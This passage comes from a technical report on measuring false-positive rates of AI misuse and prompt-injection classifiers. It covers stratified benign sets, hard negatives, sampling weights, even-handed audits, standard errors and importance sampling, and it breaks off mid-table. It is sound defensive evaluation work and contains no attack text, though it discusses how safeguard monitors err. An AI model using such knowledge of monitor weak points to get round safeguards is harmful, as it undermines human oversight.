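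People who favour a fixed public set worry that developers who choose their own benign inputs can choose flattering ones, and that outsiders can't repeat the test. Shire and Kim point to two off-the-shelf injection detectors whose developers report results only on private test sets. If every classifier is tested on the same published prompts, a difference between two false-positive rates can't come from the prompts. GovAI's technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards between models. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, including false-positive rates on benign prompts.

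Other guidance leaves developers to choose the benign inputs themselves. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The institute's summary of these steps focuses on stopping misuse and doesn't mention harmless users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warns that systems tuned to catch most misuse often refuse harmless requests, and it lists precision and recall (another name for the TPR) among the properties to test. Precision depends on the benign inputs, so developers who follow this advice still have to decide which ones to use.

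### What a stratified set can and can't do

A stratified set can replace both a random sample and a collection of hard negatives. The evaluator divides harmless traffic into strata, one of which contains the hard negatives, and tests enough inputs from each to measure the classifier's false positive rate there. The average of these rates, weighted by each stratum's share of real traffic, estimates the false positive rate users will experience. The rate for the hard-negative stratum shows whether the classifier can recognise misuse or only its topic.

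A stratified set built from private logs doesn't allow a fair comparison between companies. If company A reports an FPR of 0.17% and company B reports 0.54%, B may have a worse classifier, or it may have more security professionals among its customers. If both publish results by stratum, a reader can recalculate B's FPR by weighting the strata as A does, much as demographers adjust death rates for age. That works only if B's hard negatives are about as hard as A's, which nobody outside the two companies can check.

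Running both classifiers on the same public prompts removes this doubt. Developers should therefore also test on a fixed public set and report that result separately. If they mixed the public prompts into the stratified set, the average would no longer describe their own traffic.

### The target category and the deployment

The first step is to write down what counts as misuse. The AI Security Institute suggests turning a policy line, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a requirement for the safeguards, and stating which attackers the developer has in mind. For a benign set, the definition also has to cover what the policy allows. Otherwise, one labeller may treat a request to break into a practice server on a training course as harmless and another as an attack.

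The evaluator should also describe the deployment: the product, its users, their languages, the usual input length, and whether the classifier sees one message or a whole conversation. A benign set that suits one product can be wrong for another from the same company. Akinrele and Gowda warn that detectors tested only on conversational prompts may meet very different text when a system also reads retrieved documents and tool output. A sample of chat messages would therefore be a poor benign set for an agent that mostly reads emails and web pages.

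### The unit and the sampling frame

The unit of the reference set is whatever the classifier makes one decision about, such as a message, a conversation or a tool output. The choice of unit affects the results because long conversations contribute more messages. If 90 conversations have one message each and another 10 have 40 messages each, the long ones make up 10% of the conversations but 82% of the messages. A random sample of messages would come mostly from long conversations, which may be more technical than short ones.

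If one customer's automated script sends a fifth of all requests, it will supply about a fifth of a random sample of requests. That proportion is correct for estimating how many alerts reviewers will face, but an evaluator who wants to estimate how many customers will run into a false alarm should sample customers first and then requests from each.

The sampling frame is the set of units the evaluator can draw from, and it seldom covers all traffic. Some customers' contracts may forbid the company from storing their requests, and an earlier filter may already have blocked the requests that look most like attacks. The evaluator can't sample this missing traffic but can record roughly how much of it there is. The frame should also cover several whole weeks, because people ask different things at weekends or before exams.

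Privacy limits which logs a company can keep and who may read them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that stored logs help developers find what a classifier misses, but that many users may not want anyone to keep their conversations. Removing names and addresses reduces the intrusion, but if the redaction software leaves placeholders in the harmless logs and the positives come from hired testers, a classifier can learn that text with placeholders is harmless. Running the same software on the positives prevents this.

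### Defining strata before seeing scores

The evaluator should define the strata before running the classifier, drawing on the policy, advice from people who work in the field, and complaints about earlier systems. Anyone who has already seen the scores can divide the inputs in a way that makes the classifier look better. For example, a developer might discover that most false alarms come from crime fiction and then decide that fiction is a special case. Someone who notices a troublesome group later can still report it, but should say when they defined it and check the finding on new data.

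Each harmless input has to belong to exactly one stratum, so the scheme needs a catch-all stratum for inputs that fit no other. The rules for assigning inputs to strata should refer to the content of the input and be clear enough for a second person to apply. In cybersecurity, a hard negative might be a request for working attack code, or for a step-by-step account of a break-in, that serves a purpose the policy allows.

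Three or four topic strata are usually enough. Language and length matter too, but crossing four topics with five languages and three lengths would give 60 groups, many of them almost empty. It is simpler to record the language and length of every input and break down the results by each afterwards.

### Estimating the shares

To estimate how common each stratum is, the evaluator draws a random sample of traffic and sorts it with a topic labeller, such as a keyword list or a prompted language model. The labeller will make mistakes, so people need to check some of the requests it marks and some it doesn't.

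Suppose the labeller marks 3.5% of the sample as related to security. Reviewers find that 80% of the marked requests really are, along with 2 out of 1,000 unmarked ones. The share of security requests is then about

$$3.5\% \times 0.8 + 96.5\% \times 0.002 \approx 3.0\%.$$

If the reviewers judge that one in six of these requests fits the rule for hard negatives, these make up 0.5% of traffic and other topic-adjacent requests make up 2.5%. The estimate is sensitive to the unmarked requests because there are so many of them. If the reviewers had found 6 in 1,000 instead of 2, the total would have been 3.4% instead of 3%.

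The labeller should be independent of the classifier under test. Suppose both rely on the same language model, which misclassifies heist stories as cybersecurity requests. The classifier will flag the stories, and the labeller will put them in the security category. The false alarms on fiction are then counted as false alarms on security requests, so the problem with fiction goes unnoticed. Using the classifier's own scores to define strata would be worse, because a "hard" stratum made up of flagged benign inputs has an FPR of 100% by definition.

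### Sampling weights and a worked example

Hard negatives are too rare for a random sample to supply many of them. At 0.5% of traffic, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 requests to find 1,000. If they read only the requests that the labeller marked, about one in seven is a hard negative, and they need about 7,000. (The labeller misses some, so the set should also include any that reviewers find among the unmarked requests, with a correspondingly larger weight.)

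Sampling a rare stratum more heavily distorts the overall result unless the evaluator corrects for it with sampling weights. An input's sampling weight is the number of requests in real traffic that it represents. The table shows a test set for the traffic just described and a classifier's results on it at a fixed threshold.

| | Ordinary | Topic-adjacent | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmless traffic | 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
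| Inputs tested | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests per million that each input represents | 48.5 | 12.5 | 5 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.05% | 1% | 20% |
| False alarms in the test | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms per million harmless requests | 485 | 250 | 1,000 |

The last row adds up to 1,735 false alarms per million, so the overall FPR is 0.17%. The overall AUROC uses the same shares:

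$$0.97 \times 0.998 + 0.025 \times 0.97 + 0.005 \times 0.80 = 0.996.$$

Without the weights, the evaluator would count 230 false alarms in 23,000 inputs and report an FPR of 1%, about six times too high. The unweighted mean of the three AUROCs is 0.923, which would be right for a product where a third of harmless requests were hard negatives, but here only one in 200 is.

The results for each stratum should also appear beside the average. Despite an average AUROC of 0.996, the classifier ranks the hard negative as more suspicious than the attack in one in five pairs of the two. Hard negatives also cause 58% of the false alarms.

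If hard negatives are really 1% of traffic, more than the evaluator estimated, the overall FPR is 0.27% instead of 0.17%. Someone can make that correction later without rerunning the classifier. A company that wants to offer the classifier to a security firm can reweight the results in the same way. If the firm's traffic is split 60%, 30% and 10% across the strata, the AUROC would be 0.970 and the FPR 2.3%, provided that its requests within each stratum are similar to those tested.

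Company B's FPR of 0.54% could arise in the same way. Suppose B's three strata have FPRs of 0.08%, 1.5% and 12%, and make up 90%, 7% and 3% of its traffic. With the shares in the table, its overall FPR would be 0.18%. B's classifier would then be about as good as A's on this measure, and nearly all of the gap would come from B's mix of traffic.

### Matching positives and negatives

Harmful inputs usually come from hired testers or experts, and ordinary harmless inputs come from logs, so the two groups differ in length, format, language and position in the conversation as well as in harm. Collecting harmless inputs by the same route as the harmful ones removes many of these differences. For instance, testers can write both kinds of request in the same session and through the same interface. The target-group background that Phillips and colleagues tested in ecology is based on the same reasoning.

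This kind of matching suits the hard negatives but not the ordinary traffic. If the evaluator dropped every short message because attacks tend to be long, the ordinary stratum would no longer represent what people send. It is better to keep that stratum as a random sample and check how much of the result could come from unwanted differences such as length.

The evaluator can test this by training a simple model on those features alone, as in the metadata baselines for injection probes. For example, a model given only the length of each input might have an AUROC of 0.90 against ordinary traffic and 0.55 against hard negatives. Length could then account for much of a classifier's success on ordinary traffic, but very little of its success on hard negatives. The evaluator can investigate further by comparing positives and negatives of similar length.

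A high baseline doesn't prove that the classifier uses the shortcut. Real attacks may also be longer than ordinary messages, in which case length is useful evidence. But if testers wrote the attacks, their length partly reflects the testers' instructions, and a real attacker could write something shorter.

### Blind labels and an even-handed audit

Labellers should not see the classifier's scores or know where each input came from. A labeller who knows that the classifier gave a request 0.98 may start looking for reasons to call it harmful. General reviewers can handle most of the ordinary stratum, but borderline requests need experts in the relevant field. If the experts disagree, the request can go into a borderline group whose results are reported separately, because discarding it would make the test easier.

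Real misuse in the logs tends to end up among the hard negatives because it looks like them. Suppose 0.01% of requests are misuse, all of it about security. If the labellers miss it, it makes up about 2% of the apparent hard negatives, and a higher share of the requests that the classifier flags.

Auditing "benign" inputs that score high therefore makes sense, but auditing only these inputs biases the results. Suppose reviewers recheck the 200 flagged inputs among the 1,000 hard negatives in the example and decide that 20 of them are misuse. If the evaluator moves these 20 to the positives, the classifier gets credit for catching every one. Had the reviewers also checked the 800 unflagged inputs, they might have found another 8. The classifier would then have caught 20 out of 28, or 71%.

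Auditing only the false alarms can lower the FPR even if the set contains no misuse, because reviewers sometimes disagree with the first label, especially on hard negatives. If they wrongly reclassify 10% of the 200 false alarms as misuse and those examples are removed, the FPR falls from 20% (200 of 1,000) to 18.4% (180 of 980).

In an even-handed audit, reviewers label a mix of high-scoring inputs and randomly selected low-scoring ones without seeing the scores, and they apply the same rule to every input. If reviewers check a quarter of the low-scoring inputs, each case of misuse they find there counts four times in the estimate. The evaluator should decide beforehand what to do with relabelled inputs and report the results under both the old and the new labels. The evaluator can then use the contamination formula to roughly estimate how much the remaining errors matter.

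### Separate data for tuning

A developer who chooses the threshold on the test set will pick one that happens to suit those inputs, so the reported error rates will be too low. The same applies to choosing between versions of a classifier or rewording a language model's prompt. Developers should make all these choices on separate data, which must have the same strata and weights as the test set if they are aiming for a particular FPR in deployment.

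The weights also matter when choosing a threshold. Suppose the operator wants an overall FPR of 0.1% but ignores the weights and picks the threshold that flags 0.1% of a tuning set built like the one in the table. That allows 23 false alarms. If all of them are hard negatives, they represent only 115 requests per million, so the real FPR is about 0.012%. The threshold is then far stricter than intended, and the classifier will miss misuse it could have caught.

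A random split may not keep the two sets apart, because logs and synthetic data contain many near-copies. A user may send the same request ten times with small changes, and some copies would end up in each set. All inputs from one user, or from one template, should go in the same set. Shire and Kim split their own data this way, keeping together prompts derived from the same seed text.

The overlap between training and test data can be large. Kramár and colleagues made 2,147 long attack inputs by inserting short requests into code repositories. They had to remove 1,711 of these inputs because the short requests matched ones in the training data, which left 436 for a clean test.

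### Working without access to traffic

Academic researchers and companies that have not yet launched a product have no product traffic to sample. They can still collect harmless inputs from other sources and measure a classifier on each kind, but they can only guess how common each kind would be in real traffic.

WildChat is a useful stand-in for ordinary traffic because real people wrote the prompts. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations, so users knew that others would read what they typed, and people with confidential work had good reason to stay away. When Anthropic's researchers used WildChat to set thresholds for two systems, the refusal rates on production traffic came within a factor of three of the target. This suggests that WildChat can predict a general chatbot's refusal rate to the right order of magnitude, but not precisely.

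LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from websites where people tried out and compared language models in 2023. These people probably sent more riddles, test questions and deliberate provocations than ordinary users do. The dataset also has placeholders instead of people's names, which creates the shortcut described above unless the positives have them too.

Both collections consist of conversations with chatbots that are several years old, so they contain little that resembles an agent's tool outputs or a request with a whole code repository attached. Both also include attempts to make a model misbehave, so evaluators can't assume that every prompt is harmless. Because the collections are public, a developer may have trained their classifier on them.

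Experts can write requests for the hard-negative stratum. A virologist or a security analyst knows what colleagues ask and can confirm that a request is legitimate. However, experts writing test prompts tend to produce clear, complete questions with an obvious purpose, whereas a busy analyst might paste in malware and type "what does this do". It helps to ask experts for requests they have sent at work, before telling them what the classifier looks for.

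None of these sources shows how common hard negatives will be in a new product, so it is best to report the results by stratum and calculate the overall FPR for a range of shares. Using the FPRs from the worked example and holding topic-adjacent requests at 2.5% of traffic, the overall FPR is 0.09% if hard negatives make up 0.1% of traffic and 1.1% if they make up 5%. A developer who could tolerate 1.1% can launch, but one who could tolerate only the lower figure needs to learn more about the future users first.

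A gradual launch is one way to do that. The Frontier Model Forum describes staged releases in which a developer starts with a small, closely monitored group and uses what it learns about usage to plan the next stage. Verified companies and researchers often get access before the general public, so the early shares may not last, and the developer should estimate the shares again at each stage.

### Reporting results for each group

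Research on toxic comments offers a useful format for showing how a classifier treats different groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier that gives high scores to rude or disrespectful comments. An early version also gave high scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay", probably because abusive comments in the training data often contained them.

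The format compares inputs in the group with the background, which means all the other inputs. It uses three AUROCs:

- *Subgroup AUC* compares positives and negatives within the group. A low value means that the classifier can't tell them apart there.
- *Background-positive, subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC* compares positives outside the group with negatives inside it. A low value means that harmless inputs in the group score too high, so they are likely to raise false alarms.
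- *Background-negative, subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC* compares negatives outside the group with positives inside it. A low value means that harmful inputs in the group score too low, so the classifier is likely to miss them.

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of the classifier on 77,000 simple sentences made from templates, half of them toxic. These are the results for three of the 50 identity terms:

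| Term and version | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "homosexual", early | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| "homosexual", later | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| "gay", early | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| "gay", later | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| "straight", early | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| "straight", later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Among sentences containing "homosexual", the early version ranked toxic ones above harmless ones almost perfectly. But a toxic sentence without the word outscored a harmless sentence with it only 43% of the time. No single threshold could have worked for sentences both with and without the word, and an evaluator who looked only at the subgroup AUC would have missed the problem.

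For a misuse classifier, the group could be all inputs in German. If the subgroup AUC is 0.97 and the BPSN AUC is 0.80, the classifier separates misuse from benign text well within German but scores all German text too high. A separate threshold for German would remove most of the false alarms. If the subgroup AUC were also 0.80, a new threshold would not be enough, and the developer would probably need better training data in German.

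The AUROC for a stratum, as used in the worked example, combines two of these measures. It compares all positives with the negatives in one group. If a share $v$ of the positives belongs to that group, then

$$\text{stratum AUROC} = v \cdot \text{subgroup AUC} + (1-v)\cdot \text{BPSN AUC}.$$

If 10% of the misuse is in German, the first set of figures gives 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.82. A reader could not tell from the 0.82 alone whether the classifier misunderstood German or just scored it too high.

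The format is less useful when the group is defined by the topic of the target category. Nearly all requests for help with a cyberattack are about security, so there are hardly any positives outside the group to compare with. The format does work for a classifier that covers several kinds of misuse. Comparing harmless security questions to requests for help with chemical weapons would show whether the security questions score higher than serious misuse of another kind.

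The three AUROCs can also miss differences that matter at a fixed threshold. In one of the simulated examples, the classifier scores everything in a group somewhat too high, but all three AUROCs remain at 0.99 or above because nearly every positive still outscores every negative. Borkan and colleagues therefore add a measure that compares the group's negatives with the background's negatives, or the group's positives with the background's positives. It ranges from -0.5 to 0.5, with 0 meaning that the two tend to score equally, and is 0.42 in the simulated example. An operator with one threshold can detect much the same problem by measuring each group's FPR.

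The format also needs realistic inputs. When the team tested the same classifiers on real comments that people had labelled for toxicity and identity mentions, the AUROCs were generally lower and varied more between groups than on the template sentences. The classifiers also did badly on real comments mentioning the groups whose terms had scored worst in the templates, so testing on templates alone would have revealed the right problem but underestimated its size.

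### What to disclose

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the overall figures for a different mix of traffic and to judge whether the inputs were suitable. A report on a misuse classifier should give:

- the definition of the target category, including what the policy allows
- the product, languages, dates and unit, and any traffic that the sampling frame leaves out
- the rule for each stratum, with examples, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing scores
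- each stratum's share of traffic, with its uncertainty and the method used to estimate it
- the number of inputs tested in each stratum and their sampling weights
- the source of the positives, and how well length, format and source alone separate them from the negatives
- the AUROC and FPR for each stratum, the TPR at the same threshold, and the weighted totals
- the data used to choose the threshold
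- who labelled the inputs, what they could see, how often they agreed, and how many labels the audit changed
- the result on a named version of a public set, and whether the training data included similar prompts.

Even careful reports omit some details about their benign sets. Kramár and colleagues describe where each of their benign sets came from and list 33,132 short ordinary prompts and 812 long ones in the test split. They don't list the size of either set of hard negatives, so readers have to infer those sizes from the reported percentages.

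The same team sets a good example in disclosing the effect of its error weights. The main results give a missed attack a weight of 5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower weighted error than the selected probe. An appendix repeats the analysis with a weight of 1 and new thresholds, and the probe then has the lower error (0.88% against 1.32%). Readers can see that the ranking depends on how much a missed attack matters to them.

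Companies can't publish their users' conversations, and a public list of hard negatives might help attackers learn what the classifier lets through. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers may withhold some details from some parties, and it suggests that third parties gather or assess the evidence while the public gets a redacted version. For a benign set, the company could publish the rules that define each stratum, each stratum's share of the set, and the results, and let an outside evaluator relabel a random sample of the inputs under a confidentiality agreement.

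## How to make the estimates stable

Two teams can follow the same procedure on the same traffic and still report different results by chance. Suppose each team tests 2,000 inputs from every stratum of the earlier worked example, where the true FPR on ordinary traffic is 0.05%. On average, the classifier will flag one of the 2,000 ordinary inputs, but it will flag none about 37% of the time and two about 18% of the time. If the results for the other strata are the same, a team that sees no false alarms on ordinary traffic will report an overall FPR of 0.125%, and a team that sees two will report 0.222%.

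### How many inputs an FPR needs

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate usually contains the true value 95% of the time. For an FPR of $p$ measured on $n$ independent harmless inputs,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

When the false positive rate (FPR) is small, the standard error of its estimate, as a fraction of the FPR, is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of false alarms. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 false alarms. At an FPR of 0.1%, that takes about 100,000 benign inputs.

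If the classifier flags nothing, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the true FPR may be higher than zero. In that case, an upper 95% bound is the FPR $p$ that would leave a 5% chance of no false alarms on $n$ harmless inputs. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 812 long programming requests, so its true FPR on such requests could be as high as 0.37%. A developer who wants to claim an FPR below 0.01% needs about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms.

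Thresholds are subject to the same chance error. Suppose an operator aiming for an FPR of 0.1% picks the threshold that flags 20 of 20,000 tuning inputs. The true FPR at that threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.15%, and a second sample of 20,000 would give a different threshold. An evaluator who bootstraps an interval for the TPR at a fixed FPR should therefore choose the threshold again in each resample. The interval still covers only chance error, and a threshold set on one application's traffic may not suit another's.

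Results also vary when a classifier is retrained. The best threshold for one PIDS-Bench detector ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 over five training runs. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times with different random starting values and kept the run that did best on validation data. For one design, the median run had a weighted test error of 7.6% and the chosen run 4.5%.

The team's chart combines error bars that measure different things. The bars for probes show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training and selection. They leave out the chance error from a limited test set, which matters for the small sets of hard negatives. The bars for prompted language models show only that chance error, because the team ran each model once with its randomness turned off.

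### A standard error for AUROC

AUROC is an average over pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each input appears in many of them. The standard error therefore has to come from the inputs. For each positive, let $V_i$ be the share of negatives that it outscores. For each negative, let $W_j$ be the share of positives that outscore it. (Ties count as half.) With $s_V^2$ and $s_W^2$ for the sample variances of these shares,

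$$\text{SE}(\text{AUROC}) = \sqrt{\frac{s_V^2}{m} + \frac{s_W^2}{n}},$$

where $m$ is the number of positives and $n$ the number of negatives. Statisticians call this DeLong's method.

In this report's first example, the three positives outscored 100%, 100% and 75% of the four negatives. One negative scored below two of the three positives, and the others scored below all three. The formula gives a standard error of 0.118 for the AUROC of 0.917, so we can learn very little about the classifier from seven inputs.

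The formula also shows why a huge benign set can't make up for a shortage of positives. Suppose both kinds of share have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard error is 0.0077. Increasing the negatives to 100,000 lowers it only to 0.0071, but increasing the positives to 2,000 with the original 1,000 negatives halves it to 0.0039.

For a stratified benign set, the evaluator computes each positive's $V_i$ as a weighted average over the strata. The second term becomes the sum of $w_k^2 s_{W,k}^2/n_k$, where $w_k$ is the share of stratum $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of inputs tested from it. The stratum AUROCs are not independent, because they all use the same positives. If those positives happen to be unusually easy to detect, every stratum's AUROC will be too high.

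### Which stratum needs more labels

The standard error of a weighted FPR combines the errors of the strata:

$$\text{SE}(\text{FPR}) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}.$$

Kramár and colleagues use a formula of this form to calculate the weighted error of their prompted models, with error weights in place of traffic shares. The table shows the traffic-share calculation for the worked example, where the strata make up 97%, 2.5% and 0.5% of harmless traffic and have FPRs of 0.05%, 1% and 20%. The overall FPR is 0.17%. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

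| Inputs tested | Error from ordinary traffic | Error from topic-adjacent inputs | Error from hard negatives | Overall standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 in each stratum | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| 50,000 ordinary, 2,000 in each of the others | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

With 2,000 inputs in each stratum, nearly all the uncertainty comes from ordinary traffic, although it accounts for only 28% of the false alarms. One extra false alarm in the ordinary traffic sample raises the overall estimate by 0.049 percentage points, compared with 0.00025 for one among the hard negatives.

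The standard error of the overall FPR is smallest when about 83% of the labels go to ordinary traffic and the rest are split roughly evenly between the other two strata. With 3,000 labels, that leaves about 230 hard negatives. Their FPR of 20% would then have a 95% interval of about 15% to 25%, too wide to show whether an update had cut it to 17%. The hard-negative stratum therefore needs enough labels for a precise estimate of its own FPR. With 2,000, the interval is about 18% to 22%.

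Calculating the best split also requires knowing the FPRs in advance, as Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) point out in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They instead give each stratum labels in proportion to its size. An evaluator who has tested an earlier version of the classifier, however, can use those results as a rough guide to the FPRs.

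The estimated stratum shares also have sampling error. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 random requests and find 25 hard negatives. The estimated share is 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.1 points. Because the FPR on hard negatives is about 20 points higher than on ordinary traffic, this adds an error of 0.02 points to the overall FPR. Combining this with the 0.012-point error in the table gives a total of 0.023 points, most of which comes from the shares. Sorting more random requests into strata would reduce the total error, while testing more ordinary inputs would barely change it. This calculation assumes that reviewers agree on what a hard negative is.

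### Requests that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that the inputs are independent. But requests from one user tend to be similar, as do prompts written from one template, so a classifier that wrongly flags one will probably flag others. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. A misuse test set translated into ten languages could have the same problem.

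The effective sample size is the number of independent inputs that would give the same precision. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so DROP's 9,622 questions were worth about 9,622 / 3.05² ≈ 1,030 independent ones. If every group has $b$ inputs and the correlation between the results of two inputs in the same group is $\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (b-1)\rho}.$$

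For example, 20,000 requests from 2,000 users who sent ten each, with a correlation of 0.2, are worth about 7,100 independent requests.

The cluster bootstrap estimates the uncertainty without a formula for the correlation. It works as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 users at random from the 2,000 in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the requests of every user drawn, and compute the FPR.
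3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose the classifier flagged ten of the 20,000 requests, an FPR of 0.05%. If the ten false alarms came from ten different users, the interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.085%. If they all came from one user, it runs from zero to about 0.15%, because many resamples leave that user out and a few include them three times. A bootstrap that resampled individual requests would give the narrower interval in both cases.

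*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that resamples whole clusters. For AUROC, the evaluator also has to resample the positives, and if each positive has its own matched negative, the pair should be resampled together. Cluster resampling needs a reasonable number of clusters. A thousand hard negatives from eight templates form only eight clusters, and resampling them can't show how the classifier would handle a new template.

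Repeated runs of a prompted language model on one input also form a cluster. If the model's verdict varies from run to run, Miller recommends averaging several answers per question and treating the average as one observation. In his example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of a single answer. More repeats could cut it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He also suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which would show readers when a large test set is built from a few templates.

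### Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs

If two classifiers score the same inputs, part of the luck cancels out. A sample with unusually difficult inputs makes both look worse, but has less effect on the difference between them. Suppose classifier A flags 400 of 2,000 hard negatives and classifier B flags 360:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 320 | 80 |
| A doesn't flag | 40 | 1,560 |

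Classifier A's FPR is 2 percentage points higher than B's. If the two FPRs had come from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 1.24 points, and the difference could be due to chance. A paired test uses only the 120 inputs on which the classifiers disagree. If their true FPRs were equal, we would expect each to raise about half of these false alarms, but A raised 80 and B raised 40. The paired standard error is 0.55 points, which gives a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.1 points in favour of B.

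For AUROC, the evaluator can draw bootstrap resamples of the inputs, compute both classifiers' AUROCs on each resample, and measure the spread of the differences. If the inputs come in groups, each resample should again consist of whole groups. Miller notes that the gain from pairing requires no extra data. However, a paired test requires each classifier's result on every input, so others can't run one if developers publish only totals.

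Comparing many classifiers produces some differences by chance. Ten classifiers make 45 pairs, and testing every pair on three strata takes 135 tests. If all ten were equally good, about seven of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The library in *evalci* corrects for this across all comparisons, including those a user might not have reported.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to compare several models at once, a mixed-effects model that jointly estimates the differences between models and between clusters. Its simplest version assumes that all clusters are equally uniform. User traffic may not fit this assumption, since one user may send near-copies of a single request while another sends unrelated ones. Clustered standard errors are then a useful check.

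### Finding rare errors with fewer labels

*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that with random sampling, the number of labels needed to measure a TPR to a given standard error is inversely proportional to the base rate. If 1 query in 10,000 is misuse and the classifier catches 90% of it, measuring the TPR with a standard error of 3 percentage points would take about a million labels.

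Importance sampling reduces the amount of labelling needed by picking suspicious inputs more often, then correcting for this with sampling weights. An input that was ten times as likely to be picked as in a random sample counts one-tenth as much. The classifier's score is a convenient guide to which inputs are suspicious.

The risk of an unstable estimate comes from the inputs with low scores. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90 cases of misuse and leaves a million queries unflagged, of which 10,000 scored just below the threshold and 990,000 scored much lower. Reviewers label 5,000 queries from each group. They find four cases of misuse just below the threshold and none among the low scores. Each label in the first group represents two queries, so the estimate is eight missed cases and a TPR of 90/98, or 92%.

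Each label in the low-scoring group represents 198 queries. If the reviewers had found one case of misuse there, the estimated TPR would have been 30%. Even with none found, the 3/*n* bound allows for almost 600 missed cases, which would mean a TPR of 13%. If the reviewers had skipped the low-scoring group, they would have reported a TPR of 92% with no sign of a problem, and labelling more queries near the threshold would not have revealed it.

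Marchant and Rubinstein's general condition is that every input that could affect the result must have some chance of selection. They suggest, among other things, mixing the score-based sampling with ordinary random sampling, which makes the labels reusable for other measures. Mixing also limits the weights. If a fifth of the draws are random, no input can count for more than five times what it would in a purely random sample. Choosing inputs with a second, unrelated classifier would also help, because the classifier under test gives low scores to the misuse it fails to recognise.

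If the scores are informative, sampling by score can save many labels. Marchant and Rubinstein's method updates the sampling probabilities as labels arrive. They tested it on seven datasets, mainly using the F1 score. On one with 1,075 negatives for every positive, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the score-based methods. Where the classes were more balanced, random sampling was competitive. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used a simpler version, taking 60 observations from each of ten score bands and reweighting them, which cut the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

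Importance sampling with poorly chosen probabilities can do worse than random sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared sampling methods on six classification tasks, none of them about misuse. With 100 labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, random sampling had 7.8 times the mean squared error of importance sampling. With 50 labels on a small breast cancer dataset, that ratio was 0.92, so importance sampling was slightly less efficient than random sampling. Combining it with stratification raised the ratio to 1.65. With 80 labels on another digits dataset, importance sampling alone did better than the combination (3.4 against 2.2).

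*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses importance sampling every day to estimate what share of the content viewed by its users breaks its rules. The system selects content based on view count and a risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that everything has some chance of selection. The share of rule-breaking content in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone.

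Dobi and colleagues also simulated sampling that relies more heavily on the score. Selecting inputs with probability proportional to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. With the fourth power of the score, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with proportional sampling, because a few inputs with enormous weights dominated the estimate. The effective sample size was only about 1% of the number of labels. The small constant doesn't prevent this, because an input with a tiny chance of selection gets a huge weight when it is picked.

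Labelling errors also limit the method, because a low base rate reduces a labeller's precision just as it reduces a classifier's. Pinterest's labeller is a language model. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. Misuse may be rarer still, so people would have to check the apparent cases before using them to calculate a TPR.

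### When the traffic changes

A larger sample reduces chance error but not the variation caused by changes in traffic. A news event can fill the traffic with questions about nuclear weapons for a week, and a new product for security teams can permanently raise the share of hard negatives. Dobi and colleagues find that much of the day-to-day variation in Pinterest's figures comes from shifts in topic and inconsistent labelling rather than sampling error, and that more labels alone don't make such figures more trustworthy.

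An evaluator can keep two benign sets, one frozen and one refreshed. The frozen set contains the same inputs at every evaluation, so the evaluator can compare successive versions of a classifier with a paired test. However, the frozen set gradually becomes less like current traffic, and developers may tune their classifiers to it. The refreshed set, drawn from recent traffic every month or quarter, gives current shares and error rates, but its results can change even if the classifier doesn't.

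Suppose the refreshed sample gives these results in January and July, with the same positives both times:

| | January share | January AUROC | July share | July AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
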